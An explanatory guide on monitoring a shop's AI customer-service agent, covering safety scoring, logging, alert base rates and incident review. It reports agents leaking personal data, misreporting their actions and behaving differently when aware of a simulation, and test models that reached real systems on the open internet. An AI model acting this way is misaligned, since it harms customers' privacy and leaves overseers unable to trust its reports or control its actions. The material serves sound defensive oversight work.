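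Scoring safety separately can give a high safety score to an agent that fails early. An agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in it, so the researchers marked such criteria "not applicable" and left them out of the safety score. Suppose one agent gives up before eight of ten safety criteria apply and meets the other two, while another finishes the work and meets nine of the ten. The first scores 100 per cent for safety and the second 90 per cent, though the first faced few of the risks. The institutes therefore also counted how often a criterion did not apply.

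No agent completed every task both correctly and safely. Agents often finished the job but opened records they did not need or sent information to people who should not have received it. IMDA also describes a separate trial by Google and Singapore's government, in which an agent that filled in applications for social assistance showed the same weakness. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details the application did not require. A shop that checks only for wrong refunds would miss such leaks, and the affected customers may never find out.

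The joint test also exposed faults in the method. Simulated users sometimes swapped roles with the agent, and the judge model sometimes applied criteria differently from how the researchers had intended. Some agents behaved as though they knew they were in a simulation, so they may act differently with customers. Others misreported what they had done. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often agents leak data, but these problems show that somebody should read a sample of conversations before trusting an automatic score.

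### From the log to a new test

After launch, monitoring begins with a log, the record of what the agent did. For the shop with the headphones, the log should contain:

- the conversation, and the account the customer logged in with
- every tool call, its result and the time, including calls that a guardrail blocked
- the state of the order before and after any change
- each approval, refusal and handover, and who decided it
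- the versions of the model, instructions, policy and tools

IMDA also recommends recording the model's written reasoning, but warns that this may not faithfully explain its actions. Nobody should be able to delete the log of a failure. But the logs hold addresses and complaints from thousands of people, so the shop must restrict who can read them and limit how long it keeps ordinary conversations.

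Ordinary code can check much of the log as it arrives. It can compare each refund with the price of the order, confirm that the order belongs to the customer and count how many refunds one account has received. A language model can read the conversations for things that code cannot recognise, such as a customer who keeps citing a promise nobody made. Each check needs a planned response, so that staff do not have to invent one during an incident. The shop might choose these:

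| What the check finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A refund larger than the price paid | Block it and stop the agent in that conversation until a person has looked |
| An attempt to open another customer's order | The same |
| A claimed promise that no record contains | Hold the refund and have a person review it the same day |
| Refunds on one product at three times the usual rate | Switch off automatic refunds for that product and investigate |
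| A customer who had to repeat herself several times | Add the conversation to the weekly review |

The responses in the table shut down as little of the agent as possible. If the shop switches off one tool, the agent can still answer questions about deliveries, whereas switching off the whole agent sends every customer to staff at once. The shop still needs a way to switch off the whole agent, and should test it before an emergency. It also has to decide what happens to requests in progress, because stopping the agent between a cancellation and the matching refund could leave a customer with neither goods nor money.

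Undoing an action is easier if the shop has planned for it. Holding a refund for an hour before it leaves the shop's account barely inconveniences an honest customer and gives staff time to cancel it. Once the money has gone, the shop can only ask for it back. Staff can also search the log for every other order that the same fault affected and correct those before the customers complain.

Each incident should then become a test. The shop recreates the order and the customer's messages, and checks that the corrected agent refuses the refund in repeated runs. It should add a second test in which an honest customer makes the same request with a valid claim. The shop needs to rerun both tests after any change to a prompt, policy, model or tool, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid, as Pan, Hong and Xie point out. They also warn against counting incidents without recording how much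 the system was used. Twelve wrong refunds in a month would be much more alarming out of 400 refunds than out of 40,000.

### Why most alerts are false

A monitor that reads conversations for signs of manipulation will produce mostly false alarms, even if it is quite accurate, because few customers are manipulative. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 conversations are. The monitor catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

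- real alerts: 0.90 × 200 = 180
- false alerts: 0.01 × 99,800 = 998
- all alerts: 180 + 998 = 1,178

Only 180 of the 1,178 alerts, or about 15 per cent, are real. In general, if b is the share of manipulative conversations (the base rate), s the share of them that the monitor catches and f the share of honest ones it wrongly flags, then:

share of alerts that are real = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

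When manipulation is rare, reducing false alarms raises the share far more than catching more manipulative customers does. Catching every one would raise it only to 17 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 64 per cent.

If every alert led to an automatic refusal, the shop would turn away 998 honest customers to stop 180 dishonest ones. Holding each flagged refund for a person to review is fairer, but at five minutes per alert the reviews would take 98 hours. Staff who find nothing wrong in 85 per cent of cases may also start dismissing alerts without reading them.

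A second automatic check can shorten the queue if it uses different evidence. Suppose the shop compares each flagged claim with the delivery record, and this clears 90 per cent of the false alerts but also, by mistake, 10 per cent of the real ones. That leaves 162 real alerts and about 100 false ones, which staff can review in about 22 hours. However, 38 manipulative conversations now go undetected instead of 20. A second language model reading the same conversation would probably help less, because the same lies could fool it, as happened with Seymour Cash in Project Vend.

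Staff cannot learn from alerts what the monitor misses, so they also need to read some conversations it did not flag. Sampling these purely at random is inefficient. The first monitor leaves 20 manipulative conversations among 98,822 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only an 18 per cent chance of including at least one. But if 5,000 of the unflagged conversations ended in a refund, including all 20 manipulative ones, a random 1,000 of those 5,000 would almost certainly include at least one of the 20. The shop should still read a few conversations of every other kind, because refund records would not show that an address had been leaked.

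### Problems found months later

Even a complete log helps only if somebody checks the relevant part. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reached the open internet during a test, although its instructions said it was in a simulation. Anthropic discovered this only months later, according to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*. The company had already reviewed more than 141,000 test sessions after three similar cases, but that review missed some sessions, including the one from January.

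In the three earlier cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner, Claude did have access, and it treated real systems as part of the exercise. These incidents are weak evidence of how often a shop's agent would misbehave, because no customer deceived the agents and Anthropic had run the models without the cybersecurity safeguards of its released versions. They are better evidence of how hard such incidents are to detect, since a company with unusual expertise and a record of the sessions still took months to find one of them.

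The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that Anthropic began its review in response to a disclosure by OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reportedly took about a week to trace that activity to its own testing, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The model recognised that its target was real and stopped in only one of the incidents that Anthropic first disclosed. A company should therefore give outsiders an easy way to reach a person who can investigate.

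Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR may read records from outside the period of the incidents, which matters because the first review failed by leaving sessions out. A shop can guard against the same problem by comparing the agent's log with the payment system's records. If the payment system shows 4,950 refunds by the agent last month and the log contains only 4,900, the first job is to find the missing 50, since no check of the log could have included them.

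A small fault also costs more the longer it goes unnoticed. If 20 customers a day each get an £80 refund by telling a false story, the shop loses £1,600 if it notices after one day and £96,000 if it notices after 60. It should therefore record, for every incident, when the first wrong action happened and when a person first knew about it. If the shop only counts incidents, the count could fall simply because it has become slower at finding them.
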